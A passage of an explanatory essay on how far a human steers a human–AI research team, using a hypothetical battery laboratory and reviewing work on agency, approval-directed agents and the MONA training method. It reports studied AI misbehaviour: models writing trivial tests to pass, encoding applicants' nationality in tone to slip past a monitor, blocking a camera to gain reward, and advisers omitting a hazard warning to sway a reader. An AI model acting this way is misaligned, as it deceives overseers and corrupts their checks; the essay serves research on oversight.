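| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% | Left |

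A mouse that wants cheese and knows about the change will switch direction. A clockwork mouse that always turns right will do equally well in the first row, but it won't switch in the others. The test detects this difference, which nobody could see by watching the two mice under the original conditions.

To record the result, Kenton and colleagues add a second layer to the graph. Each variable has a counterpart in this layer that represents the rule producing it, such as how slippery the ice is or how the mouse decides. If changing the ice changes how the mouse decides, they draw an arrow from the ice's rule to the mouse's rule. They can then find out what the mouse wants by cutting links in the graph. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse will stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

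They prove that this procedure recovers the correct graph under certain assumptions, including that agents always respond in the best way. Outside those assumptions, it can identify agents that aren't there. The system also needs some way to learn about the change. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so by this test the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most trained AI systems the same way. Once training ends and the program stops changing, the program alone generally fails the test, but the training process that shaped it passes.

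### The test applied to a ranked list

The ranked list has a similar graph:

```
report shown → recipe mixed → battery lifetime
```

Suppose the new cells will work in a hot warehouse, where the second-ranked recipe lasts longer than the first, and the assistant swaps the two when somebody tells it this. This looks like the mouse switching direction, but the assistant's own action is to show a report, so the test should also change the effect of showing it. Suppose the researcher distrusts first choices and always mixes the second recipe on a list. Karnofsky's program will still put the best recipe first, because its report doesn't depend on her habits, whereas an agent that wanted long-lived batteries and knew her habit would put the best recipe second.

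So the test can distinguish the tool Karnofsky described from an adviser that uses its reader to reach a goal. A developer could run it by telling an assistant about different reading habits and checking whether its rankings change. Passing once wouldn't prove much, since the assistant might respond to some habits and not others.

Kenton and colleagues give an example in which this kind of influence is easy to overlook. Some researchers had proposed a recommendation system that chooses content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than actual clicks, and judged that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if engineers build the user model from records of past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the predictions, and then the recommendations. The system is then adapting to its own influence on people. If the engineers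 obtain the model another way, the system may not adapt like this. The original graph is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from it which design is safe.

The closest example to a human–AI team is a pair of programs that engineers call an actor and a critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action would bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. The critic's score depends only on how accurate its prediction is, and the actor's score depends only on choosing the action the critic rates highest.

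In a version of this example with batteries instead of rewards, the critic predicts that recipe A will last 900 charges and recipe B 1,100, so the actor picks B. If the chemistry then changes so that A lasts 1,200 charges and B lasts 700, the critic revises its predictions and the actor picks A. But if someone changes the chemistry and holds the predictions at their old values, the actor still picks B, because it responds to the chemistry only through the critic. The critic scores as well for correctly predicting 700 charges as for correctly predicting 1,200. Neither program aims at long-lasting batteries, but together they reliably pick the recipe that lasts longest.

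In their detailed graph, Kenton and colleagues find two agents with different goals. They warn that an analyst who leaves out the actor's agency will wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to affect the reward. Their coarser graph, which they also consider accurate, merges the two programs into one agent that seeks reward. This formalizes the relocation argument that an honest predictor can become part of a goal-seeking agent when something else always acts on its best prediction.

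But a researcher can do more than the actor. She may know some chemistry, or test one cell before making a thousand. If the assistant's ranking is out of date and she rejects recipe B because her test cell died, her choice responds directly to the chemistry. If she would have mixed B regardless of the test, she is doing only what the actor does. Kenton and colleagues remark that people can be almost perfect agents in some situations and as easy to manipulate as tools in others.

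### Looking for the planner inside a cat

The actor and critic are simple enough that someone can take them apart and see how they fit together. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a harder case in their 2021 conversation. Ngo pointed out that the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, does something impressive that looks more like recognising patterns than searching for good outcomes. He wondered why a planning system couldn't also work without searching for outcomes. Yudkowsky agreed about the visual cortex and added that no animal is only a visual cortex.

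Ngo and Yudkowsky then tried to find where a cat does its planning. Ngo suggested that most of it happens between the part of the brain that recognises the mouse and the part that moves the limbs. Yudkowsky was willing to say that the rest of the cat does more of the searching than the visual cortex. But he warned that this way of reasoning is dangerous in general, because someone could inspect every neuron, find no search in any of them, and conclude that the cat isn't searching, even though the whole cat ends up with a mouse from many different starting points.

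Yudkowsky explained that a cat doesn't need to compare imagined plans. When it fails to catch a mouse, small parts of its brain may change, and the next time those parts respond differently, without any visible search. Their responses all help to catch the mouse because past failures shaped them. Any part of the brain that doesn't change after a failed hunt is, to that extent, outside this loop. People also learn like this, but they do more explicit planning, which Yudkowsky gave as part of the reason humans have spaceships and cats don't.

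A human–AI team can work like the cat. Suppose the researcher asks the assistant only for facts about the last cell that failed, never for a plan. Each time, she writes down what she learns and changes one ingredient. After 200 cells she has a good electrolyte, although neither she nor the assistant ever compared thousands of recipes. The search took place through repeated changes over six months, so an inspector who read any one of her questions would find nothing resembling a powerful search.

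What changes after a failure also helps show which loop a part belongs to. A printed chemistry handbook stays the same when a cell dies, so it is outside the loop, however useful it is. The researcher's notes and her next choice are inside the loop because they change. Whether the assistant is inside depends on whether she tells it about the failure.

Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, makes a related point in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan. When he moves his hand, he sees the result at once. A language model's outputs also change the world, because people publish them or act on them, but the results reach its training slowly, if at all. In the battery laboratory, the researcher supplies the missing feedback. She runs the cell, types in the result, and gets a different list. The pair has learned something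 even if the model itself is unchanged.

The assistant may also belong to another loop. Suppose its developer retrains it on users' ratings of its answers. The researcher rates the plan on the day she reads it, four months before the cell dies, so the assistant changes in response to her rating but not to the cell's failure.

### The whole team as the agent

Long before language models, philosophers and social scientists argued that the unit that does the thinking can be larger than one person. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps addresses in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up where it is. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and therefore counts as part of his mind.

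If Clark and Chalmers are right, the assistant that supplies facts could be part of the researcher's mind. She would still be the agent, but the agent would include the assistant. The comparison works less well for the ranked list. Otto once knew the address and wrote it in the notebook himself, whereas the assistant gives the researcher a recipe she has never thought of, chosen by comparisons she has never seen.

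In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how sailors on a US Navy ship work out the ship's position. Some take bearings on landmarks, others pass on and record the numbers, and someone draws lines on a chart. The position comes from the crew, their instruments and their routine working together. Hutchins's account explains how a team can compute something that no member computes alone, but it doesn't settle whose goal the computation serves.

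Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right. One of their reasons is that a group's judgement can differ from its members' judgements. Suppose three people in the battery laboratory must decide whether to approve a recipe, and all agree to approve it only if it is safe and lasts for 1,000 charges.

| | Is it safe? | Will it last? | Approve it? |
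|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The three reject the recipe if they vote on it directly, but approve it if they vote on the two questions and draw the conclusion from those results, even though two of them think it should fail. Their opinions are the same either way, so the difference comes from the procedure alone. This is a good reason to count the procedure as part of the combined system. The same thing could happen if one of the three were an AI.

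Kulveit wants a theory that covers agents made of other agents. He calls something an agent when a description of it in terms of its goals is short and efficient. "The cat is chasing the mouse" is much shorter than a physical description of every muscle. The same kind of description often works for a department, its company and its employees. By this standard, "they are trying to double the battery's life" describes the researcher and her assistant very well.

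He told Filan that the mathematics for such cases doesn't yet exist. Game theory describes agents at the same level, such as two people or two countries. Social choice theory describes how members' preferences combine into a group decision, but it isn't well suited to describing influence in the other direction, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal. In markets, influence runs both ways, since prices affect traders and traders affect prices, but Kulveit thinks buying and selling is too limited a form of interaction to describe most groups.

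His example of what can go wrong is a cult, whose members lose some of their agency to the group. If asked, they approve of what they are doing, because they now want what the group wants. An analyst who compared the members' preferences with the cult's would find close agreement. A well-functioning family also shapes what its members want, but each member can do more because they belong to it.

This matters for the battery researcher because her preferences aren't fixed either. After a year with the assistant, she may come to care most about the properties it predicts well. She would then approve its plans sincerely, and a check that only compared the result with her wishes would reveal no problem. Kulveit has a similar worry about companies, which already run on a mixture of human thought and software. They could gradually move more of the thinking to AI and remain agents while the people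 inside them lose power.

Some philosophers of biology set a stricter standard, under which very few teams would count as agents. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) discusses three conditions. An agent must set itself apart as an individual, doing so must give it norms for what is good or bad for it, and it must use those norms to regulate how it interacts with its surroundings. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. The battery team doesn't obviously maintain itself in this way, and it can disband without anything dying. But *Transforming Agency* also notes that a language model can tell you to take an umbrella even though it has no body to pick one up. A team that doesn't meet the three conditions can likewise still affect the world, for example by mixing a bad recipe.

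### Where to draw the boundary

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the question has no answer until someone chooses a frame of reference. The paper uses four conditions for agency: a boundary between the system and its surroundings, actions that originate inside it, a goal, and behaviour that adapts in pursuit of that goal. It argues that each condition depends on a choice by the observer.

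They illustrate the boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick may belong with the person or with the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. A wall knocked over by a wrecking ball seems to be pushed, while a bird flapping its wings seems to act, but a formal account of this difference depends on which causes the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues accept that the result of their own test likewise depends on which variables are in the graph, so the actor and critic could be two agents in one graph and a single agent in another.

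An observer must also choose what counts as a goal, because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. To exclude such cases, the observer needs a further principle, such as counting only goals that help to predict what the system does. Adaptation raises the same problem. An assistant that gives a different answer when the researcher types in a new result looks adaptive, but if it is following one unchanging rule that turns each input into an output, an observer could equally say that it hasn't adapted.

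Abel and colleagues give a philosophical argument for this, without a proof or a formal definition of a frame. They argue persuasively that an observer has to choose, but their examples don't justify their claim that the choice is arbitrary. For a given question, some boundaries lead to much better answers than others. For example, there is good reason to include a blind man's stick when explaining why he avoids a kerb, but not when measuring his weight.

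Agency may also lie in more than one place. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), which concerns conversations between people and human-like chatbots, divides agency into intention, execution, adaptation and boundary-setting. With the ranked list, the researcher carries out the plan and sets the boundaries, and both partners adapt. Intention is harder to assign because it includes forming both goals and plans. Here the researcher forms the goal and the assistant forms the plan, which is the division the relocation argument is about.

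### Verdicts on the battery team

The table shows how each approach applies to the three versions, assuming that the researcher usually takes the top plan on a ranked list and reports her failures to the assistant.

| Approach | Assistant supplies facts | Assistant ranks plans | Assistant runs the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose preferences direct the thinking (*Cyborgism*) | The researcher | The researcher, as far as the grading rule captures what she wants | Mostly the assistant, within her goal |
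| What would act differently if actions had other effects (Kenton and colleagues) | The researcher | The pair; the researcher separately if she tests plans herself | The assistant, if it learns from results |
| What changes after a failed battery (the cat) | The researcher and her notes | The pair | The assistant and its records |
| What a short description by goals fits (Kulveit, in Filan) | The researcher | The pair | The automated laboratory |
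| Relative to a frame (Abel and colleagues) | Depends on the boundary | Depends on the boundary | Depends on the boundary |

The approaches mostly agree when the assistant supplies facts and when it runs the robot. They differ on the ranked list, where three of the five favour treating the pair as the agent. Those three aren't independent evidence, because they are all based on how a system's behaviour responds to results and largely leave out who began the project or why. The verdict would also depend on the researcher's habits. If she tested every plan and often chose the fourth-ranked one, she would count as an agent by almost any of these standards.

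Which answer matters depends on what someone wants to know. To predict which electrolyte the laboratory will use next month, it helps to study what the choice depends on. If the researcher always takes the assistant's top-ranked plan, the assistant's grading rule will predict the choice better than her opinions will. If she rejects half the plans, predicting the choice also requires understanding how she decides.

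A pair can be the best unit for predicting a recipe even when nobody can sensibly hold the pair responsible for it. If the recipe starts a fire, people will ask what the researcher could have known, whether she skipped a test, and whether the developer sold an assistant that hid the risk. List and Pettit argue that organised groups such as companies can also bear responsibility, but a researcher and her assistant have little of that organisation. People also dispute scientific credit, because someone can deserve credit for a good question without having found the answer.

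The pair is the right unit to examine for danger, because the harm comes from the recipe that gets mixed. A safety inspector who examined each member separately could find that the assistant has no goal of its own and that the researcher has excellent intentions, and still miss a dangerous search that the two carry out together. The danger depends on how strong that search is and what it leaves out, not on whether the pair is called an agent. Making the pair safer requires changing a particular part of it, and improving the researcher's judgement helps only if a different judgement from her would lead to a different electrolyte.

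## When does a human's choice shape the outcome?

To steer a result, a person must make a choice that affects it and have some idea of what the effect will be. A battery researcher who picks recipes by rolling dice changes the result every time, but she isn't steering it because she has no control over the direction of the change. A researcher with excellent judgement isn't steering either if the laboratory mixes the top recipe whatever she says.

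### Measuring a choice in bits

Information theory gives a rough measure of how much a choice can change. One bit is the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Three such answers pick out one plan from eight, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so a choice among eight equally likely plans conveys 3 bits. If some options are likelier than others, a choice conveys less on average. The formula is

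H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of an option and Σ means adding up the results for all the options. Mathematicians call H the entropy of the choice. A reviewer who approves 95% of the plans she sees conveys

−(0.95 × log₂ 0.95) − (0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits

per decision. Her colleagues could guess her answer in advance and nearly always be right, so they learn little by hearing it. She would need about ten of these decisions to convey as much as one free choice among eight.

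| Decision | Bits conveyed |
|---|---|
| Picks one of eight equally likely plans | 3 |
| Picks one of five equally likely plans | 2.3 |
| Takes the top plan of eight 93% of the time, and each other plan 1% of the time | 0.56 |
| Approves 95% of plans, one at a time | 0.29 |
| Approves everything | 0 |

The battery assistant narrowed 10,000 possible recipes to a list of five. If every recipe was initially equally likely to be used, this narrowing took about 11 bits of selection, and the researcher's pick from the list adds at most 2.3 bits. She contributes less than a fifth of the total selection even if she chooses freely, and far less if she usually takes the top recipe.

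These figures are only upper limits on her steering. Suppose 5% of the plans are bad. A reviewer who rejects exactly those plans uses all 0.29 bits to separate good plans from bad ones. A reviewer who rejects every twentieth plan to look careful has the same approval rate, but her answers contain no information about the plans. Mutual information measures how much of the information in a reviewer's decisions is about the plans. The careful reviewer from the earlier example passes 90% of acceptable plans and 5% of bad ones. When 90% of proposals are acceptable, each of her decisions conveys 0.69 bits, but only 0.24 of those bits are about whether the plan is acceptable.

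### The limit on control

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated that a regulator needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances that require different treatment. He called this the law of requisite variety. Suppose any of eight contaminants might get into the electrolyte, and each needs its own remedy. If the laboratory stocks only two remedies, and neither gives the same result for two different contaminants, it will end up with at least four different results. In bits, 3 bits of disturbance minus 1 bit of response leaves at least 2 bits of uncontrolled variation.

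Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a related limit for physical systems. They compared a controller that acts blindly with one that looks at the system first, and measured how much each could reduce the uncertainty about the system's state:

reduction after looking ≤ best reduction without looking + information gained by looking.

Their simplest example works like a light switch in a dark room. The switch is equally likely to be on or off, and the only possible actions are to flip it or leave it alone. Without looking, neither action helps, because the switch is still equally likely to be on or off afterward. Looking once gives one bit of information, which is enough to make sure the switch ends up off. Looking is unnecessary if the room also has a button that always turns the light off.

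A reviewer has a button like that, since she can reject everything. That would avoid every bad plan without her reading any of them, but she would also get no battery. She reads the plans so that she can accept the good ones. If her decisions contain no information about the plans, she does no better by reading them than by following a rule fixed in advance, such as "always approve" or "always reject". The same follows from Touchette and Lloyd's result on controllers for any controller that observes a system but learns nothing about it.

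The limit also applies to chaotic systems, where small uncertainties grow. If the uncertainty doubles at each step, a controller has to gain at least one bit of information per step to stop it growing. So if a long project's later course is hard to predict, approving it at the start isn't enough, and the reviewer has to keep checking it as it proceeds.

However, less uncertainty isn't always better. A laboratory whose cells always die on the first day has no uncertainty about their lifetime. Touchette and Lloyd therefore described limiting entropy as necessary but not sufficient for control. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), later researchers extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis to more general measures of cost.

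### Why one bit may matter most

Bits measure how many possibilities a choice rules out, not how much anyone cares about the ones that remain. The researcher could make 20 bits of choices about a file name and the colour of the label without affecting the battery. Her choice between the longest-lasting cell and the one that stores the most energy is at most one bit, but it sets the goal for all 13 bits of choices the assistant then makes to find a recipe.

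A taxi passenger makes one choice, between the station and the airport, and the driver makes dozens of turns, but the passenger still decides where they both end up. Similarly, the fact that the researcher makes only a small share of the choices herself doesn't show that the assistant is in charge. Who matters more depends on how different the results would be if she had chosen differently, and how much she or anyone else would care about the difference.

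But a goal of a few bits can't specify everything she wants, so a request for a battery with a longer lifespan could lead to a cell that stores less energy. The assistant may have learned from other people's requests what else she would probably want. If it hasn't, she may not notice what she left out until the battery is on sale.

### A generator that works as advertised

Wentworth (2020), in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, imagined a user who gets what he asked for and still causes a disaster. The user asks GPT-N, a fictional successor to GPT-3, to design a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. It works perfectly, he publishes the plans, and soon much of the world has clean power. But the design is also easy to turn into a bomb, and nobody can take back the plans once they are public. GPT-N would have told him about the bomb risk if he had asked, but he didn't think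 to.

By the measures above, the user had plenty of control over his electricity supply. He chose the goal, he could have rejected the design, and the generator did what he expected. His choice to publish also greatly changed the world, but in a way he never considered.

Wentworth concluded that a tool isn't safe if its safety depends on the user asking the right questions. He compared it to a table saw, whose dangers people can see. But powerful AI is most valuable for problems too complicated for people, where the dangers are also hardest to see. He would rather designers build in the protection, as in saws that stop when they touch skin, because then it has to be done right only once, instead of every time someone uses the tool. If each user has a 0.1% chance of missing a vital question, the chance that at least one of 1,000 users misses it is 63%.

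One commenter objected that nothing is safe in every possible use; a knife, for example, isn't safe for a baby. People who favour tools usually claim only that a tool won't work against its user, and the fusion story doesn't contradict this. The commenter also doubted that users would keep making mistakes at the same rate, since accident rates have fallen for centuries as people learned what causes accidents. If the chance of disaster is 1% in the first year and halves every year after, the total chance never reaches 2%.

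This is a good answer for table saws and most battery fires. It is less convincing for published bomb designs, because people reduce accidents largely by studying earlier ones, and here the first accident might be too large. A human inventor could make the same mistake without AI after years of work, but she would probably learn a lot about the device along the way, including how it can explode. A user who receives the finished design in an afternoon hasn't had the chance to learn this.

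Another commenter suggested a worse version, in which 99% of the people who invent such a generator notice the danger and keep quiet, and the other 1% publish. A model trained to imitate published text would then imitate the inventors who didn't notice.

One proposed remedy was an assistant that waits to carry out a request until it has good reason to believe the user understands the consequences. It would have kept discussing the generator with the man in the garage until he understood what it could do. That would have helped him, provided the assistant chose the right consequences to discuss and described them fairly.

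### A list written for its reader

Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents* (2012), asked what happens when an assistant's descriptions aren't fair. In his first, simple case, someone asks a tool to prevent human suffering, and it lists one plan to kill everyone and another to cure all diseases. The reader picks the cure. Armstrong thought a real list would be much longer and harder to judge. The plans would consist of steps like funding a certain laboratory or emailing a certain politician, and the reader would have to rely on the tool's summary to know what the steps would lead to.

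The list can also depend on how the reader will react to it. A program might score each plan by what would happen if someone carried it out, or by what would happen if it showed the plan to this particular reader. The two scores can give very different rankings. Suppose the old cell lasts 500 charges and the researcher keeps it if she rejects the new recipe. The program can show her one of three reports:

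| Report | Charges if she uses the recipe | Chance she uses it | Average charges if she sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A, with a warning about toxic gas | 1,200 | 30% | 710 |
| Recipe A, without the warning | 1,200 | 95% | 1,165 |
| Recipe B, which gives off no gas | 1,000 | 90% | 950 |

If the program scores recipes as though someone had already carried them out, leaving out the warning gains nothing, since both reports on recipe A score 1,200. But if it scores the effect of showing each report, leaving out the warning raises the score from 710 to 1,165 and ranks that report first. Including the researcher's reaction in the calculation is enough to cause this, even if the program doesn't dislike her or have any lasting goal.

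The researcher still picks freely and may even feel that she has considered the options. But her preference for avoiding toxic gas affects only what the program shows her, not which recipe she uses.

Armstrong added that people will stop a plan if they see it going wrong, so a plan to kill a list of people one by one would fail after the first few deaths. A program that predicts human reactions will therefore favour plans that people don't want to stop or can't stop. It may also favour plans that require people to keep consulting it, since a capable adviser makes most plans work better.

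Several commenters thought he had described the wrong machine, since Karnofsky's tool doesn't score its report by how the reader responds. Another commenter noted that predicting the response could also help, because a program that expects operators to reject a plan to kill everyone won't propose one. In the table, predicting the response similarly moves recipe B above the honest report on recipe A, which is useful advice for someone who would never use a recipe that gives off toxic gas.

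The objection holds for Karnofsky's program, and the test from *Discovering Agents* could check whether a given assistant works that way. But developers train modern assistants instead of writing their scoring rules by hand. If they reward an assistant for results that come after a person has read its advice, they reward it for affecting what that person does.

### Letting the human's opinion set the direction

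In *Approval directed agents*, Paul Christiano (2014) proposed building AI that acts on a human's opinion of each action instead of pursuing a result. The AI estimates how highly the human would rate each available action if they thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano's later post, *Abstract approval-direction*, restated the rule as picking the action that the operator would consider good "upon reflection".

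A machine that plays chess to win will make a brilliant move even if Hugh doesn't understand it. Arthur won't, because he only makes a move if he expects Hugh to think it is good. Arthur's decisions are therefore limited by whichever of them is less able. Christiano gave several reasons why Hugh would still want Arthur. Hugh doesn't have to rate most actions, because Arthur predicts his ratings. The Hugh that Arthur imagines can use assistants and computers, and can spend hours on a choice that the real Hugh would make in seconds. Arthur could also help design a better overseer for the next machine.

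The way Hugh rates actions can change what Arthur does. Suppose Arthur reaches a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for waiting, so he crosses. If Hugh instead gives 0.995 to waiting when the bridge is safe, because an unnecessary wait does little harm, Arthur waits. So Hugh's ratings have to reflect how bad a mistake would be as well as which action is best.

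Christiano expected this design to fail more gently than one with a fixed goal. If Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, Arthur will do careless work, but he won't pursue a mistaken goal against Hugh's wishes. Christiano was unsure whether such a machine would be useful without an extremely powerful overseer, whether developers could teach it from examples what Hugh would approve of, and whether it would develop internal goals in order to predict Hugh.

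If Arthur, an AI assistant, tries to win high future ratings from Hugh, a human, it may deceive or brainwash him to get them. *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* (2026) explains how approval direction might avoid this. Arthur should judge a plan by what Hugh thinks of it now, and he strongly disapproves of plans to brainwash him. People sometimes behave like this. A man who is proud of his honesty because someone he admires values honesty usually won't lie to win that person's praise.

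The post also describes two obstacles and offers no solution to either. First, a person considers millions of plans a year, so no human could inspect all of an AI's plans, and the AI would have to rely on a learned imitation of Hugh, its overseer, which might be wrong. Second, the imitation would be limited to Hugh's knowledge, so it couldn't be used to judge an experiment the AI thinks of in a field of physics that nobody has invented.

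### MONA, one step at a time

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a training method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, and tested it at Google DeepMind. The method is for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more common. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task also strengthens the earlier actions that led to it. The model can therefore learn a long plan that no human understands, because the plan ended in a reward. If the reward was a poor measure of what people wanted, the plan may be harmful.

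MONA works like this:

1. The model takes one step of the task.
2. An overseer scores the step for its immediate quality and for how useful it is likely to be later. The overseer doesn't see what actually happens later.
3. Training makes high-scoring steps more common, using only the score for that step.
4. The model takes the next step and gets a separate score, which has no effect on how training treats the earlier step.

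The model's choice at each point is the action a that maximizes

immediate reward for a + the overseer's forecast of how much a will help later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the expected sum of all later rewards where MONA uses the overseer's forecast. A model trained with MONA can still prepare for the future, but only in ways its overseer expected to help. The overseer doesn't have to notice that a long plan is harmful, because the training doesn't reinforce the plan.

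### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues built three small test environments where a model could get a high reward by doing something undesirable over several steps. They compared two training methods that used the same scores and differed only in how far back the rewards reached.

In one environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash writes tests for a programming problem, then writes a program to pass them. The overseer checks that the tests are correct, but not that they cover the whole problem. Ordinary training produced a model that wrote correct but trivial tests, then passed them with bad programs. Its measured reward was high, but it scored low on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. The result held across ten training runs for each method, though the researchers had told the model to act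 as a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve.

In another environment, the model rewrites each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues designed the data so that nationality predicts the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor.

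The model had hidden the information in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned that she had very little disposable income. Changing the nationality labels greatly reduced the ordinary model's score but had little effect on the MONA model's, which was about as high as possible without knowing the nationality.

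This is strong evidence against relying on a reviewer who reads the output, because the monitor had access to every word and still failed to detect the message. MONA prevented the problem without making the monitor any better at detecting it.

The remaining environment was Camera Dropbox, a game on a small grid. The player is supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the game. It can get a second reward by blocking the camera with a box and then dropping two boxes into the hole. Players trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA player didn't. When the researchers made the overseer's forecasts less accurate, the MONA player had to plan further ahead to do well, but the researchers could still find a planning distance at which it completed the task without cheating.

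They also tried an auction game but left it out of their main results. They expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to take turns winning at very low prices. The bidders tried various ways of hinting at their limits but never cooperated consistently, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent.

### When approval depends on results

MONA's protection depends on the overseer not using actual results. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement by giving the rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model, letting it decide, and using the outcome as the approval score. The model quickly learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries again, because this led the fixed copy to make more profitable decisions.

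So checking what really happens, which sounds like a sensible improvement, can restore the problem. This is awkward for battery research, where the researcher wants to know whether the cell failed. MONA restricts what training teaches the assistant, but she can still learn from failed cells herself and change what she approves next time. The long-range learning then happens in her own thinking and notes, where she has some chance of understanding it.

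This arrangement can also keep an AI from proposing good but surprising ideas. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first thought was a mistake and later recognized as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA would be very unlikely to produce such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. They proved that MONA would find the best possible strategy if the overseer's forecasts were perfect. It would do at least as well as an expert if the forecasts were based on the expert's way of doing the task and training were ideal. Real overseers are less reliable, and a battery assistant trained this way might never suggest a strange recipe that works.

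The method also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. A model can still write a program that just memorizes the test answers, or word a report so that the overseer overrates it. In the recipe table above, leaving out the toxic gas warning would still be rewarded if the overseer preferred the shorter report. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised making each step small enough to judge accurately and combining MONA with better ways of judging. They did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025, which they thought people could still monitor and correct.

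In a follow-up study, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), the independent researcher Nathan Heath used the original team's released data to confirm that the ordinary player cheated 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. The MONA player never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time, but it had an overseer with perfect forecasts, which nobody has in practice. Heath replaced that overseer with simple classifiers trained on examples to recognize intended and cheating behaviour. The best player trained this way never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

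Heath's training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he ran most versions only once. As he pointed out, a player that fails at almost everything has little chance to cheat, so his result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. It does suggest that a good imitation of the overseer will be harder to build than the rest of the method.

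Training can therefore leave some long-range planning to the human, at least in small environments with an overseer who has useful foresight. Nobody has shown this for open-ended research. Even if it worked there, it would only stop the assistant from learning certain plans through its rewards. The assistant might still pick up longer-range habits from other parts of its training, and a user can still ask it to search through thousands of plans and rank them.

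### Testing whether the human steers

The most direct test is to remove the researcher's judgement from some projects and compare the results. The laboratory uses the recipe she picks from the list for a random half of the projects, and the top recipe on the list for the rest. If the cells turn out equally good and equally safe, her review isn't affecting the results, however carefully she reads. The laboratory should only try this where a bad recipe would do little harm. The comparison also can't measure the effect of her choice of goal, which influences both halves equally.

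**She sets the goal.** The laboratory can test this by changing the request. If she asks for long life and high storage instead of long life alone, the ranking should change to match. It also helps if she writes down what she wants before she sees any plans. If her later reasons for approving a plan differ from her notes, she should at least know whether she learned something or was swayed by the list toward a different goal.

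**She sees real alternatives.** Eight recipes that differ only in the brand of salt are effectively one recipe. If seven of eight plans lead to the same result and she is equally likely to pick any of them, her choice takes 3 bits, but the result reflects only 0.54 of those bits. An observer should count different outcomes rather than items on the list. Interfaces like Loom, which show the user many branches, help only if the branches lead to different outcomes. To check whether the list is missing an alternative, she could ask a colleague or a different assistant for a plan and see whether it resembles anything on the list.

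**She can predict the consequences.** Before each test she can write down how long she expects the cell to last and what might go wrong, then compare her notes with the results. If her predictions are no better than always guessing the average, her approval is weak evidence that the plan is good.

The fusion scenario shows why she must also look for effects that nobody asked about. She can estimate how many she is missing by having an outside chemist make a separate list of hazards. Suppose she finds ten, the chemist finds eight, and four are on both lists. She has found half of the chemist's hazards, so if the searches were independent, she has probably found about half of all the hazards, which makes the total about 20. Together they have found 14, which leaves about six. If they both tend to overlook the same kinds of hazard, more than six will be left.

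**She has an independent check.** In the programming experiment, the model wrote the tests that its own program had to pass. A researcher likewise has no independent check if the assistant chooses which measurements to take and then summarizes them for her. At least one piece of evidence should come from a source the assistant can't influence, such as a gas sensor she chose herself. The laboratory can test how independent a check is by recording which bad plans get past both her and the check.

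**She can afford to refuse.** Suppose refusing a plan costs her c months, following a bad plan costs L months, and she believes there is a probability p that the plan is bad. She has reason to refuse only if

pL > c.

Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to approve an AI assistant's plan. If a bad plan would waste three months and refusing would delay the work by one, she will approve unless she thinks the plan is more than 33% likely to be bad, so she may approve it despite serious doubts. If she has another plan ready and refusing would delay the work by only a week, the threshold falls to about 8%. A laboratory can find its own threshold by looking at what happened the last time someone refused a plan. It should also check how much it would lose by stopping a plan halfway, since some problems only become visible after the work has begun.

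## How far can research be divided into parts a human can judge?

A battery researcher who can't judge a forty-page plan may still be able to judge each of its steps. Decomposition means dividing a problem into parts small enough for someone to solve or judge separately. If it works for hard research, a person could supervise work far beyond her ability, because she would only have to judge parts she can understand. But the problem has to be divisible into such parts, and the whole has to be sound if each part is.

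### Hugh consults Hugh

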